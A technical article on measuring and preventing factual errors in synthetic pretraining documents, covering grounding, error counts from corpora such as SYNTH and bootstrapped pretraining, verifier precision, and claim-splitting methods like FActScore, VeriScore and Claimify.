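# Checking the factual claims in synthetic training documents before they enter a corpus

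## Synthetic training documents and the errors they contain

A synthetic document is text that a language model, called the generator, has written and that a developer intends to use as training data. It may be a textbook chapter, an encyclopedia article, a set of questions and answers, or a long report with references. The corpus is all the text on which a new model trains. Large corpora now mix synthetic documents with web pages and books by human authors, and can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). No staff could read that much, so when a generator gets a date wrong or invents a study, the mistake enters the corpus unless an automatic check stops it.

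### Why developers train on synthetic text

Human text for training is running short, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, reproduce a projection that training sets will have used up the public stock by a median year of 2028. Filtering reduces that stock further. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, note that two leading English web datasets owed their benchmark gains to filters that removed 90% of the data. Developers can get more training data from the remaining pages by having a model rewrite them. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data a standard component of training and count two trillion rephrased tokens for the Nemotron-CC project alone.

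Synthetic text can also shorten training. The data company DatologyAI reported in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) that a model with 8 billion parameters needed 23.2 billion tokens of training with its synthetic data to reach the same average score as it did after 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

These benchmark gains are weak evidence that the documents are accurate. In one comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, a generator with 1 billion parameters produced slightly better training text than one with 27 billion, judging by the average score of the models trained on it. A developer who follows that result will generate the corpus with a small, cheap model, and small models tend to store fewer facts.

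### Four kinds of synthetic document

The kinds differ mainly in how much the generator takes from a source and how much it supplies from memory.

Among synthetic documents, rephrased web text stays closest to a source. The generator receives a page and an instruction to rewrite it, for example as a table, a tutorial or a list of frequently asked questions. Some formats can still lead the generator to invent details, such as the numbers for a mathematical word problem when the page contains none.

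Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, measured errors in rephrased hospital notes, a demanding case. They had small models rephrase the notes, split a sample of the output into single facts, and used a larger model to test whether the original note implied each one. 90% of the facts from one generator and 97% from another passed this test. The most common error was misreading the clinical context. The generators also mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates, and invented names and dates where the hospital records had blanked out the real ones.

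Omission was the larger problem. On long notes, one generator preserved only 31% of the original facts. Giving it the notes in chunks of about 150 words raised that to 79%, but the share of its statements that the original notes supported fell from 90% to 87%, partly because the context for a statement was now often in another chunk.

A second kind is text expanded from seed documents, which are source texts that the generator works from without having to keep to their wording or scope. Examples include the SYNTH corpus, written from encyclopedia passages, and the output of EntiGraph, a method described in *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026). EntiGraph lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then prompts a model to discuss how pairs and triplets of them relate. It produced 455 million tokens from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens.

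Yang and his co-workers labelled 150 random sentences from the result by hand. They judged 53% to be subjective and found support in the source for 94% of the rest. The 94% figure is based on about 70 sentences, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 89% to 99%.

When a model writes from its own knowledge, the text has no source passage behind it. A model wrote Cosmopedia, an open corpus of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, by responding to prompts about chosen topics and supplying the content itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that errors should be expected in generated text even if the model never trained on a false sentence. It compares writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from errors, and shows that a model's rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice its error rate on that task. Some facts, including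 many in long reference works, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. For these facts, the paper shows that the rate of false output after the first stage of training is at least about the share of them that occurred only once in the training text.

Finally, some synthetic documents are researched reports with citations. The generator gathers sources, usually with a search tool, reads them and writes a long text that cites them. It can still make unsupported statements when it has the sources. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three commercial tools on questions about supplied documents and found unsupported statements in 2 of 15 responses from NotebookLM, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. These rates are rough because there were so few responses, and the 2025 tools are no longer current. The references themselves can also be wrong.

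### Four faults

Suppose a generator writes an article about a bridge from an engineer's report. If the article gives the opening year as 1923 and the bridge opened in 1932, that is a false statement. If it states that 1,400 people built the bridge and the report gives no number, the statement is unsupported, though it may be right. If it credits a traffic figure to a study that does not exist, or to a real study about something else, that is a bad citation. An article with none of these errors can still have a slant, which is a one-sided impression created by selection, emphasis or wording when each sentence is accurate. For example, it might mention every accident on the bridge and none of its uses.

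A document can have any of these faults without the others, so a check for one will miss the rest. For example, a true sentence may have a bad citation. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with their errors marked, puts wrong attribution in a separate category from wrong names and invented entities.

The distinction between supported and true causes the most trouble. A claim is supported when the evidence consulted bears it out. Whether it is true depends on the world, so a claim can be supported but false, or true but unsupported.

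A claim supported by its source is still false if the source is wrong. Support can also be weak evidence of truth. For example, the source collection behind EntiGraph's 94% includes science fiction, and the test counts a sentence as factual if it correctly reports a story's plot. Web pages also contain human mistakes, which rephrasing passes on.

The generator then adds mistakes of a different type. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted 620 false model answers from two test collections using error categories drawn from human writing. Only one answer fell into the categories for miswritten Japanese characters, slipped digits and wrong units or periods. The models tended to replace a name with another of the same type, such as one prime minister with another, or a number with a different one of the same length. These mistakes look plausible, so a proofreader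 sees nothing odd.

An unsupported claim may still be true, since it may lack support only because the evidence is incomplete. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared 366 days of a machine-written diary with the documented record of the man whose life it described. The record verified 12 days and contradicted 19. One screen in the audit flagged the diary's account of his education as a false premise, but he then confirmed that the account was real. A developer who deletes every unsupported claim will lose some true ones, especially on subjects with little documentation.

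### Error counts in synthetic bootstrapped pretraining

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide one of the few large counts of errors in a synthetic corpus in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. Their method expands seed documents but ties the new text to the seed more loosely than EntiGraph does. They paired similar documents within a web corpus and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the second document of each pair from the first. They then ran the model over the corpus to produce new text, without instructing it to keep to the facts of its seed. For instance, given an encyclopedia page on the 1984 film *The Karate Kid*, the model wrote a review of the 2010 remake that names Jaden Smith as Johnny Lawrence, a character from the original film.

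Yang and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 10 billion and 50 billion tokens of seed text. They drew 10,000 documents from each synthetic set and 10,000 from the real text, and had a language model sort them into three groups. Documents counted as not checkable if they were mainly opinion or concerned private or obscure subjects. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Source of documents | Not checkable | No factual error | Factual error | Error share among checkable documents |
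|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% | 2.6% |
| Synthetic, smaller scale | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic, larger scale | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% | 12.7% |

The judge found errors about eight times as often in the smaller synthetic set as in real text, and nearly five times as often in the larger one. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the additional seed data, from which the generator learned more facts and learned to stay on topic. In the smaller set, 25.6% of sampled documents were unrelated to their seed, compared with 7.8% in the larger. Both synthetic sets still improved the models trained on them. The smaller one raised average accuracy on question-answering tests by 2.3 points, so the test results did not reveal that roughly one document in seven had failed a factual check.

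The reliability of the counts depends heavily on the judge. With 10,000 documents per source, there is little sampling error. But the judge's printed prompt contains only the document and a few definitions, with no evidence to check the document against, so the verdict rests on the judging model's own knowledge. This works well enough for famous footballers. One listed error is a sentence that describes Cesc Fàbregas as about to join Arsenal when he had already left the club. The judge is much less reliable on obscure or recent facts, and on misconceptions it shares with the generator.

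The list also contains a misapplied correction that the glue brand UHU is based in Germany, not the Netherlands. The original sentence says only that the brand's owner is in the Netherlands. And since each document receives a single verdict, one wrong date counts the same as ten wrong dates.

A judge like this can support a comparison between the three sources, because the same model applied the same prompt to each and the gaps between them are too wide to dismiss. Without a measured error rate for the judge, the counts don't establish the actual share of false documents. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that correctness checks depend on a trusted reference, a rule-based checker or a judge model, and that these may be missing or unreliable for open-ended text.

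### Four rates for describing a verifier

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether evidence supports a claim or whether a citation is sound. Four rates describe its performance on a given body of text. An item is "bad" if it has the fault the verifier is meant to detect, such as an unsupported claim or a false reference.

- The catch rate, c, is the share of bad items that the verifier flags.
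- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good items that it wrongly flags.
- The base rate, b, is the share of all items that are bad before any checking.
- Flag precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact bad.

The first three determine the fourth:

precision = c·b / (c·b + f·(1 − b))

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are both bad and flagged. The bottom adds the share that are good but flagged by mistake, which gives the total share flagged.

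Suppose a verifier has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 5% of 1,000 claims are bad, it flags 40 of the 50 bad claims and 95 of the 950 good ones, so its precision is 40/135, or about 30%. If 25% of the claims are bad, the same verifier flags 200 of the 250 bad claims and 75 of the 750 good ones, and its precision rises to 73%. Measuring a verifier on test material with many errors will therefore overstate its precision on mostly sound documents.

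The denominator is the share of documents flagged, which is also the figure Yang and colleagues report. On real text that share was 1.81%. If the judge flags bad documents at least as readily as good ones, its false-alarm rate on real text is at most 1.81%. If the same limit holds for synthetic text, at least 88% of the flags in the smaller set were correct, and at least 79% in the larger. This second assumption is shaky, because a judge may well react to the odd prose of a small generator.

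The table gives no upper bound on how many faulty documents the judge missed. If the judge caught only half of the faulty documents, their true share in the smaller set would be between 28% and 30%.

A base rate also depends on whether it counts claims, sentences or documents. If 1% of claims are false and errors fall independently, about 26% of documents with 30 claims each will contain at least one false claim. In practice errors cluster, as *Not Wrong, But Untrue* observed, so fewer documents are affected but each of those contains more errors. We therefore cannot directly compare the bootstrapping experiment's 15.09% of documents with EntiGraph's 6% of unsupported sentences.

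### The order of the checks

To prevent errors, the developer first gives the generator source passages to write from, a practice known as grounding. Software then splits the finished document into atomic claims, short statements that each hold one fact and can be judged alone. Every citation is checked to see whether the work exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A verifier compares the claims with their given sources, and with the wider literature where a source is missing or may itself be wrong. The developer then decides which passages to keep, repair or drop before the document enters the corpus.

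## Writing from source passages to prevent errors

A generator without source passages has to recall every name and date, and it is least reliable on facts that appeared only once in its training text. Putting source passages in the prompt makes the task easier because the generator only has to restate the facts in them.

### How grounding works

The developer first chooses the seed documents, which limit both what the corpus can cover and how accurate it can be. Software splits these documents into passages. For each passage, it may retrieve others on related subjects, usually by converting every passage into a list of numbers and finding the lists closest to its own. The generator receives the passages with an instruction and writes its text, which the software stores with an identifier for each passage in the prompt.

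Suppose the seed is an engineer's report on a bridge, and retrieval adds a passage about the ferry that the bridge replaced. The generator can compare the two crossings without recalling the ferry's history. It can also make a new mistake, such as stating the ferry's opening year as the bridge's.

Instructions differ in how much they let the generator add. Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, uses a strict prompt to test how well models summarize. It limits the summary to information in the passage and forbids both inference and "internal knowledge". If the passage is unusable, the model must return a fixed sentence instead of a summary. *EVE* (2026), which describes a language model for Earth observation, prints a much looser prompt for generating training documents. The generator receives a document and a study strategy and must return the resulting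 document, with no conversational text. The prompt restricts the format but doesn't require the generator to keep to the facts in the document.

With the stored identifiers, a verifier can compare a claim with a few hundred words instead of searching the literature, and a developer who learns that a seed was wrong can find everything the generator wrote from it. But the identifiers don't show which sentences came from the passage and which came from the generator's memory. To show this, the generator has to cite its passages as it writes, and the verifier then has to check the citations too.

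### The SYNTH corpus

*It's All Training* (2026) describes how the French company PleIAs built SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, by grounding the text in source passages. The main seeds are 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 come from a list of "vital articles" that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain, and PleIAs added the rest to cover law, medicine and chemistry in more depth.

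Two fine-tuned models write the main part of the corpus. The first, a query model, writes 100 questions about each seed passage. PleIAs varies the type of question, its difficulty and the kind of person asking, because a single large model with rotating instructions kept producing similar questions. Software then retrieves the most similar passage from elsewhere in the seed collection. The second model receives the question and both passages, and writes reasoning followed by an answer. It learned the task from about 6,000 examples that PleIAs obtained from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

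PleIAs uses these answers to teach recall, so the training examples contain the question, the reasoning and the answer but not the passages. In another part of the corpus, the prompt includes up to ten passages, and the answer cites them.

A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. If someone asks what year the bridge burned down, and it never did, the right response is to correct the question. PleIAs included such cases because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

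PleIAs released the Wikipedia seed texts with attribution, so readers can see which passages the second model had in its prompt. *SYNTH* (2025), the company's article on the first release, presents these seeds as a guarantee that readers can trace every factual statement back to an encyclopedia, but the model's answer may depart from the passages it was given.

### How accurate the trained models were

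PleIAs tested its models by asking "What do you know about" each of 500 subjects drawn at random from the seed articles. A judge model split each response into atomic claims, following a method called FActScore, and labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided by comparing it with the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision is the share of supported claims among those labelled either supported or contradicted.

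| Model | Parameters | Trained on SYNTH | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monad | 56 million | Yes | 16.3% | 21.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Baguettotron-600M | 600 million | Yes | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 600 million | No | 31.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% | 65.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | No | 27.3% | 8.0% | 64.7% | 77.4% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 13 billion | Yes | 46.0% | 10.3% | 43.6% | 81.7% |
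| OLMoE | 7 billion | No | 33.1% | 7.0% | 59.9% | 82.6% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only about 1 billion of their parameters for any one token.

Baguettotron-600M scored well above Qwen3-0.6B, which is the same size. Its lead over the much larger Phi-4-mini is within the margins of error, which are 2.1 points for Baguettotron and 3.4 for Phi. A larger share of Baguettotron's claims contradicted the article, 11.0% against 8.0%, but it made many more supported claims. *It's All Training* ranks the SYNTH-trained models first on precision in every size class, but its figures show OLMoE slightly ahead of Baguettotron-MoE.

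*It's All Training* acknowledges that the outside models differ in architecture, data and later training as well as in grounding, and offers them as context. The choice of subjects also favors SYNTH, because its models had trained on a hundred questions for every passage used from those 500 articles.

In a closer comparison, PleIAs trained two more 600-million-parameter models with the same design, one on ordinary Wikipedia text and one on educational PDF documents. The SYNTH-trained model beat them by 11 to 17 points on general benchmarks, even after those two were trained further to follow instructions. The precision results don't cover either model. Including them would not have isolated the effect of grounding, because SYNTH also differs from an encyclopedia in its questions and reasoning. A cleaner experiment would generate the corpus again without giving the passages to the second model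 in the generation pipeline, then train on the result.

None of these tests measures how faithful the generated text is to its seeds, and *It's All Training* reports no such measurement. Its quality scores for the corpus cover properties such as educational value. One classifier gave SYNTH an average of 2.23 out of 5 and English Wikipedia 1.64. The rewritten text scored higher than the encyclopedia it was based on, so the score must reflect something other than agreement with the source.

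Measuring the trained models' precision is a poor substitute for checking the documents against their sources. Monad and Baguettotron-600M trained on the same corpus for a similar number of tokens, but Monad's precision was 42.9% and Baguettotron-600M's was 79.3%. Most of that gap must come from the models, since a very small model will get facts wrong even when its training text stated them correctly.

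### Subjects outside the seeds

PleIAs repeated the test with 600 subjects from Wikipedia articles that were not among the seeds. Baguettotron-MoE declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of the seed subjects. When it did answer, its precision fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE declined to answer for only 7% and kept a precision of 81%, as expected, since its web data had covered many of these subjects.

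Some of the 600 titles appear in SYNTH in passing, because Wikipedia articles mention one another. On the 302 subjects whose titles never appear in SYNTH, Baguettotron-MoE abstained 74% of the time, and its precision was 55%.

The refusal questions plausibly explain why the model abstained so often, though PleIAs reports no model trained without them. When the model did answer, more than a third of the decided claims contradicted Wikipedia. A developer who used it to generate documents on new subjects without giving it sources would put many similar errors into the next corpus.

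### What EntiGraph and Active Reading measured

*It's All Training* contrasts SYNTH with two earlier methods, EntiGraph and Active Reading. It argues that EntiGraph, which writes about how the people and ideas in a document relate, can introduce claims absent from the source. It also objects that Active Reading has no explicit step for verifying facts.

Both points are fair, but the published account of SYNTH's main pipeline doesn't include such a step either. *SYNTH* mentions formal checks or a judge model for "some pipelines", and reports that dropping bad reasoning improved the trained models even though it left less data. It doesn't say how many answers were unsupported.

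Each EntiGraph writing prompt contains the source document as well as the names to discuss. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), which introduced the method, gives faithfulness as the reason for including the source. The paper reports that a hand check of a subset of the output found no factual errors, but warns that harder texts might produce more. A later hand count by Yang and his co-workers found that about 6% of the factual sentences in a small sample were unsupported. PleIAs has published nothing comparable for SYNTH.

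*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, by Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley (2025), introduces a method called Active Reading. A model generates strategies for studying a document, such as drawing up a timeline or explaining an idea by analogy, then applies each one and writes out the result. Lin and colleagues generated 1 trillion tokens this way from 6 million Wikipedia articles, or roughly 167,000 tokens per article. Some strategies can bring in information from outside the document, for example by relating a new fact to what the model has already learned about a person.

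They measured the coverage and diversity of the generated text, but neither measurement would reveal a false statement. For coverage, they had a judge model determine whether the text contained enough information to answer 100 test questions. Most questions were answerable once the generator had produced 75 pieces of text for a source document. For diversity, they measured how much wording the pieces shared.

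On questions about a set of Wikipedia articles, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 16% after repeated training on the articles and 66% after training on Active Reading text. This is some indirect evidence that the text was usually right about the facts tested, because the model could hardly have scored so high otherwise. However, the test would not detect invented details, because the questions cover only what the articles contain.

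When a trained model answers wrongly, it is hard to find the cause. One of the partly trained models was asked who received a certain engineering award in 2010 and named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year according to the source document. The generator may have written the wrong year, or the model may have learned from correct text and mixed up two winners.

A model can learn more when the generator departs from its source than when it only paraphrases. On the same Wikipedia questions, a model trained on plain paraphrases reached only 26%. *Synthetic continued pretraining* likewise found that repeated rephrasing taught less than EntiGraph as the amount of text grew. Departing from the source also need not make the trained model less accurate. In that paper, models trained on EntiGraph output made fewer false claims when summarizing articles from memory than models trained on an equal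 amount of rephrased text. But neither paper reports how many more unsupported sentences the varied text contains.

Rephrasing introduces errors of its own, as the study of hospital notes found, and it is widely used. *It's All Training* lists the Chinese model Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among recent releases that rely on some form of rephrasing.

### Errors with the source in hand

Vectara runs a public leaderboard that shows how often larger models make errors in a similar task. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles under the strict prompt described earlier. The articles come from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. Vectara's own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The leaderboard reports the share of summaries that score below 0.5, which it counts as hallucinations.

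*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) quotes the leaderboard as it stood on 22 October 2026. The latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had failure rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on their summaries. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, failed on 5.6%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed on 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hobbs and Hinson sell a fact-checking product, and Vectara sells its detector, so both have a commercial interest in the problem.

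These rates measure the share of summaries that contain at least one error, so the rate per statement is much lower. If a summary makes ten statements and errors occur independently, rates of 6.5% and 19.2% correspond to errors in about 0.7% and 2.1% of statements. Longer documents are more likely to contain an error. At the same rates per statement, between 18% and 47% of documents with 30 statements would contain at least one, or somewhat fewer if the errors cluster.

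The figures also depend on the detector and the texts. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), another Vectara project, introduced a second judge because of limitations in existing detectors. This judge, FaithJudge, is a language model that is given examples of errors marked by people. Its leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists GPT-4.1 at 11.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.7%, which reverses their order on the October leaderboard. I would not choose a generator because of a few points' difference in either ranking. Both leaderboards show that strong models add unsupported statements even with the source in the prompt.

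Vectara found higher hallucination rates on long articles and on complex ones, such as a reference manual for an electronic device. Cutting sources into short passages might therefore help, but it slightly lowered the share of supported statements for the hospital notes.

### Wrong, outdated and missing facts

A generator that follows its source perfectly will repeat the source's mistakes, and expansion multiplies them. EntiGraph produced about 350 tokens for every token of source text. A wrong date that appears once in a seed can end up in dozens of synthetic documents, and their different wording can make it look as if independent sources agree. A verifier that compares those documents with the seed will miss the error. SYNTH's neighboring passage could occasionally expose a contradiction, but it comes from the same seed collection, and the software selects it for similarity rather than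 as a check.

Seeds also go out of date. If an article names the current mayor of a city, the generator can copy the name correctly and still produce a false statement once the city has elected someone else. PleIAs added 130 documents to its seeds, partly to cover events and AI research more recent than its copy of Wikipedia. These fill a few gaps but do not update the other articles. A developer can limit the damage by giving the generator the date of the source and telling it to write "as of 2025" where a fact may change.

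The first omissions come from the choice of seeds. PleIAs acknowledges that its selection reflects the interests of English-speaking Wikipedia contributors, even though about a fifth of the corpus is in other languages. The company also used only the opening section of about 40,000 articles that Wikipedia's list ranks as less important. If one of these articles explains what a drug treats in its opening and covers side effects in a later section, the generator receives no information about the side effects.

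The generator then leaves out more, as it did with the hospital notes. Checking the finished text claim by claim will not reveal these omissions, because there is no sentence to check. The coverage test that Lin and colleagues used is better suited to this. It checks whether questions that can be answered from the full source can also be answered from the synthetic text.

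## Splitting a document into claims that can be checked

A single verdict on a long document is of little use, because most of its sentences may be correct and a few wrong. Even a sentence is often too large a unit to check. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired people to check machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

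A sentence that mixes supported and contradicted claims can also mislead a verifier. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), if the evidence strongly supports two parts of a statement and contradicts a third, the support can outweigh the contradiction and the whole statement passes. Judging each part separately avoids this only if one contradicted part is enough to fail the statement. *CREDENCE* gives this rule in one passage, but in another it gives a majority vote, which would pass the same statement by two to one.

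Short claims have practical advantages too. Each one can serve as a search query, and a flagged claim shows which words need repair.

### From sentences to claims

Suppose a generator writes this about an invented bridge:

> The Aldmere Bridge opened in 1932, and trucks of up to 40 tons can cross it in dry weather. Visitors should walk over at dusk for the loveliest view on the river. Two years after the opening, the ferry closed because its passengers had switched to the bridge.

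Software first splits the passage into its three sentences. A model then removes anything that evidence couldn't confirm or refute. The second sentence is advice based on an opinion, so the model removes it. If that sentence had mentioned "the 400-meter walk", the model should have kept the claim about the walk's length and removed the rest.

Next, the model breaks the remaining sentences into atomic claims. The first sentence contains one claim about the opening and another about trucks. The last contains one claim that the ferry closed, another that it lost passengers and a third that one caused the other.

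Finally, the model adds the context each claim needs to stand alone. "It" becomes the Aldmere Bridge, "the ferry" becomes the Aldmere ferry, and "two years after the opening" becomes 1934. The model calculated 1934 from the opening year in the first sentence, so an error in that year would make two claims false.

Now suppose the verifier has the engineer's records:

| Claim | What the records state | Verdict |
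|---|---|---|
| The Aldmere Bridge opened in 1932. | It opened in 1932. | Supported |
| Trucks of up to 40 tons can cross the Aldmere Bridge in dry weather. | The limit is 40 tons in dry weather and 25 in wet. | Supported |
| The Aldmere ferry closed in 1934. | It closed in 1934. | Supported |
| The Aldmere Bridge took passengers from the Aldmere ferry. | The ferry lost half its passengers to the bridge. | Supported |
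| The Aldmere ferry closed because the bridge had taken its passengers. | It closed because a fire destroyed its only boat. | Contradicted |

If the splitter drops "in dry weather", the second claim becomes "Trucks of up to 40 tons can cross the Aldmere Bridge". The records contradict that for wet days, so the verifier flags a correct sentence. But if the generator had wrongly written "in any weather" and the splitter dropped those words, the verifier could find the 40-ton figure in the records and miss the error.

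Splitting can just as easily lose the causal link. A splitter that extracts only the closure and the loss of passengers produces two supported claims and leaves the false "because" unchecked. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives a real example, a sentence stating that a karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence that he won the championship and had the reputation does not show that the win strengthened the reputation.

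In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) have a model list the relationships in a sentence (causes, times, comparisons, negations and attributions) before splitting it. Attribution matters because "Critics called the bridge unsafe" can be true even when "The bridge was unsafe" is false.

### The FActScore formula

FActScore, the method PleIAs followed when it tested its models, turns the verdicts into a score. For a document d:

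f(d) = supported claims in d / all claims in d

The FActScore of a model is the average of f(d) over the documents it wrote, leaving out any prompts it declined to answer.

The Aldmere passage scores 4/5, or 80%. If the splitter had missed the causal claim, the passage would score 100%, so the score depends on the splitter as well as the text. Averaging document scores gives a short document as much weight as a long one. If a second document has 20 claims and all are supported, the average is 90%, although 24 of the 25 claims in the two documents (96%) are supported.

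Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there, but the assumptions would not hold for a textbook chapter on a disputed subject. Equal weighting is a problem even for plain facts, since a wrong load limit on a bridge lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong opening year.

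The formula also does not count omissions. In one example from Min and colleagues, a short biography of Mary I of England scores well because its statements are accurate, even though it mentions that she lost her place in the line of succession and never explains how she regained it and became queen.

A splitter can raise a document's score by correcting its errors. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that gives the wrong birth date. If the splitter writes the right date into the claim, the verifier finds support for it and the score goes up. The document still contains the wrong date, and a developer who trusts the score will train on it. Huang therefore also scores the splitter on whether its claims cover the original text, follow from it and avoid repeating one another.

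### What VeriScore and Claimify changed

Song and colleagues objected that FActScore extracts everything, including opinions and trivia. FActScore's prompts, reused in a later web-search system called SAFE, produced claims such as "3.2 is a number". One sentence about Longwood House, a museum, became four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. It defines these as single events or states with the modifiers needed to identify them, so "in dry weather" should stay attached to the truck limit. It gives the model context during splitting, up to three sentences before the one being split and one after, instead of repairing vague claims afterwards. The method does distinguish fiction from nonfiction, finding 0.03 claims per sentence in machine-written stories and 2.31 in continuations of nonfiction books.

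Three raters compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. They were asked to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was built to produce. They did not assess how many errors each list would expose.

VeriScore also changed the formula. With S supported claims among N extracted ones, it calculates:

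- precision P = S/N
- recall R = S/K, capped at 1
- score = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the median number of claims in responses of the same kind. If K is 20, the Aldmere passage has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.2 and a score of 0.32. The method is still used, for example with GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know* (2026). However, recall here measures only the number of supported claims, so filtering training documents by this score would favor long ones. Precision, with a separate test of how much of the source the document covers, is better suited to filtering.

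Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, introduced Claimify, a Microsoft method that adds a step for handling ambiguity. A model first reduces each sentence to its checkable content, then looks for words or grammar with more than one reading. For example, a sentence may be about advances that AI brought in energy and farming at two companies, without making clear whether each company saw both. If the context shows which reading is intended, the model rewrites the sentence and splits it into claims. If readers would probably still disagree, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing, even from its clear parts.

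Claimify puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A verifier can then see which words the splitter added, and these are the most likely to be wrong.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared the methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for both splitting and scoring. DnD, in the table below, is an earlier method that uses one prompt to split a sentence and restore its context.

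| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

Claimify's developers decided what counted as checkable, which may favor their method. Still, VeriScore's caution is a bigger problem for a corpus than for a benchmark, because details the splitter skips stay in the document unchecked. If a verifier catches 80% of the bad claims it receives, and errors are as common among skipped details as elsewhere, the whole process catches about 70% of errors with Claimify and 45% with VeriScore. Sentences that Claimify could not disambiguate also go unchecked, so a developer should send them for repair rather than count them as passed.

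### How reliable the extracted claims are

One of the best results comes from Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. Two of them checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers, and judged 409 (99.8%) faithful to the text. Thirteen of the claims (3.2%) were correct but needed the surrounding text to make sense, and Gemini had missed only three claims. The answers were easy to split because each described one person, mountain, nerve, chemical element or scientific law, which made the meaning of most pronouns obvious.

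Metropolitansky and Larson found a much larger problem with context because they used a stricter test. In their example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A reader can understand the claim, but a search may show that Smith opposes regulation of AI, and a verifier would then reject an accurate sentence.

To measure such cases, they wrote the fullest version of each claim, searched for evidence on both that version and the original, and compared the verdicts. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitting method and the search engine. Claimify had the lowest rate, but the differences were small. Some verdicts may have changed because the searches returned different pages for the two versions. Even so, a claim that reads well alone can lack a condition that determines whether it is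 true.

Results also vary with the type of text. In *Drift Inspector* (2026), three of the paper's authors rated 136 claims extracted from abstracts of language-processing papers. A good claim had to be atomic, self-contained, faithful to the abstract and about the paper's contribution. The three raters accepted 97.8%, 91.8% and 90.5% of the claims. A majority rejected each of 44 bad claims planted among the rest, so the raters were not simply lenient. The extractor most often failed by adding unsupported details or extracting background information.

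Peer reviews were much harder to split into claims. In *Peerify* (2026), a judge model scored three extractors between 0.33 and 0.52 out of 1 on whether their claims stood alone, and between 0.31 and 0.45 on whether the claims were atomic. Reviews are full of phrases such as "the method" and "Figure 1", which are unclear without the paper.

Long reports with citations pose similar difficulties. For *DEER* (2025), evaluators extracted 728 claims by hand from two reports. They had to distinguish claims with their own citation from claims that relied on a citation elsewhere in the same section or in an earlier one. A splitter given only the three preceding sentences can't recover a source named two pages earlier, so it also needs the headings and a record of earlier citations.

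Cost is less of an obstacle. *Drift Inspector* reports extracting 346,010 claims for about $40. At that rate, extracting a billion claims would cost about $116,000, not including the cost of checking them.

### When splitting improves the verdict

Splitting a document into good claims doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 399 complex rumors posted on Twitter during five news events. A model split the rumors into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim as true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

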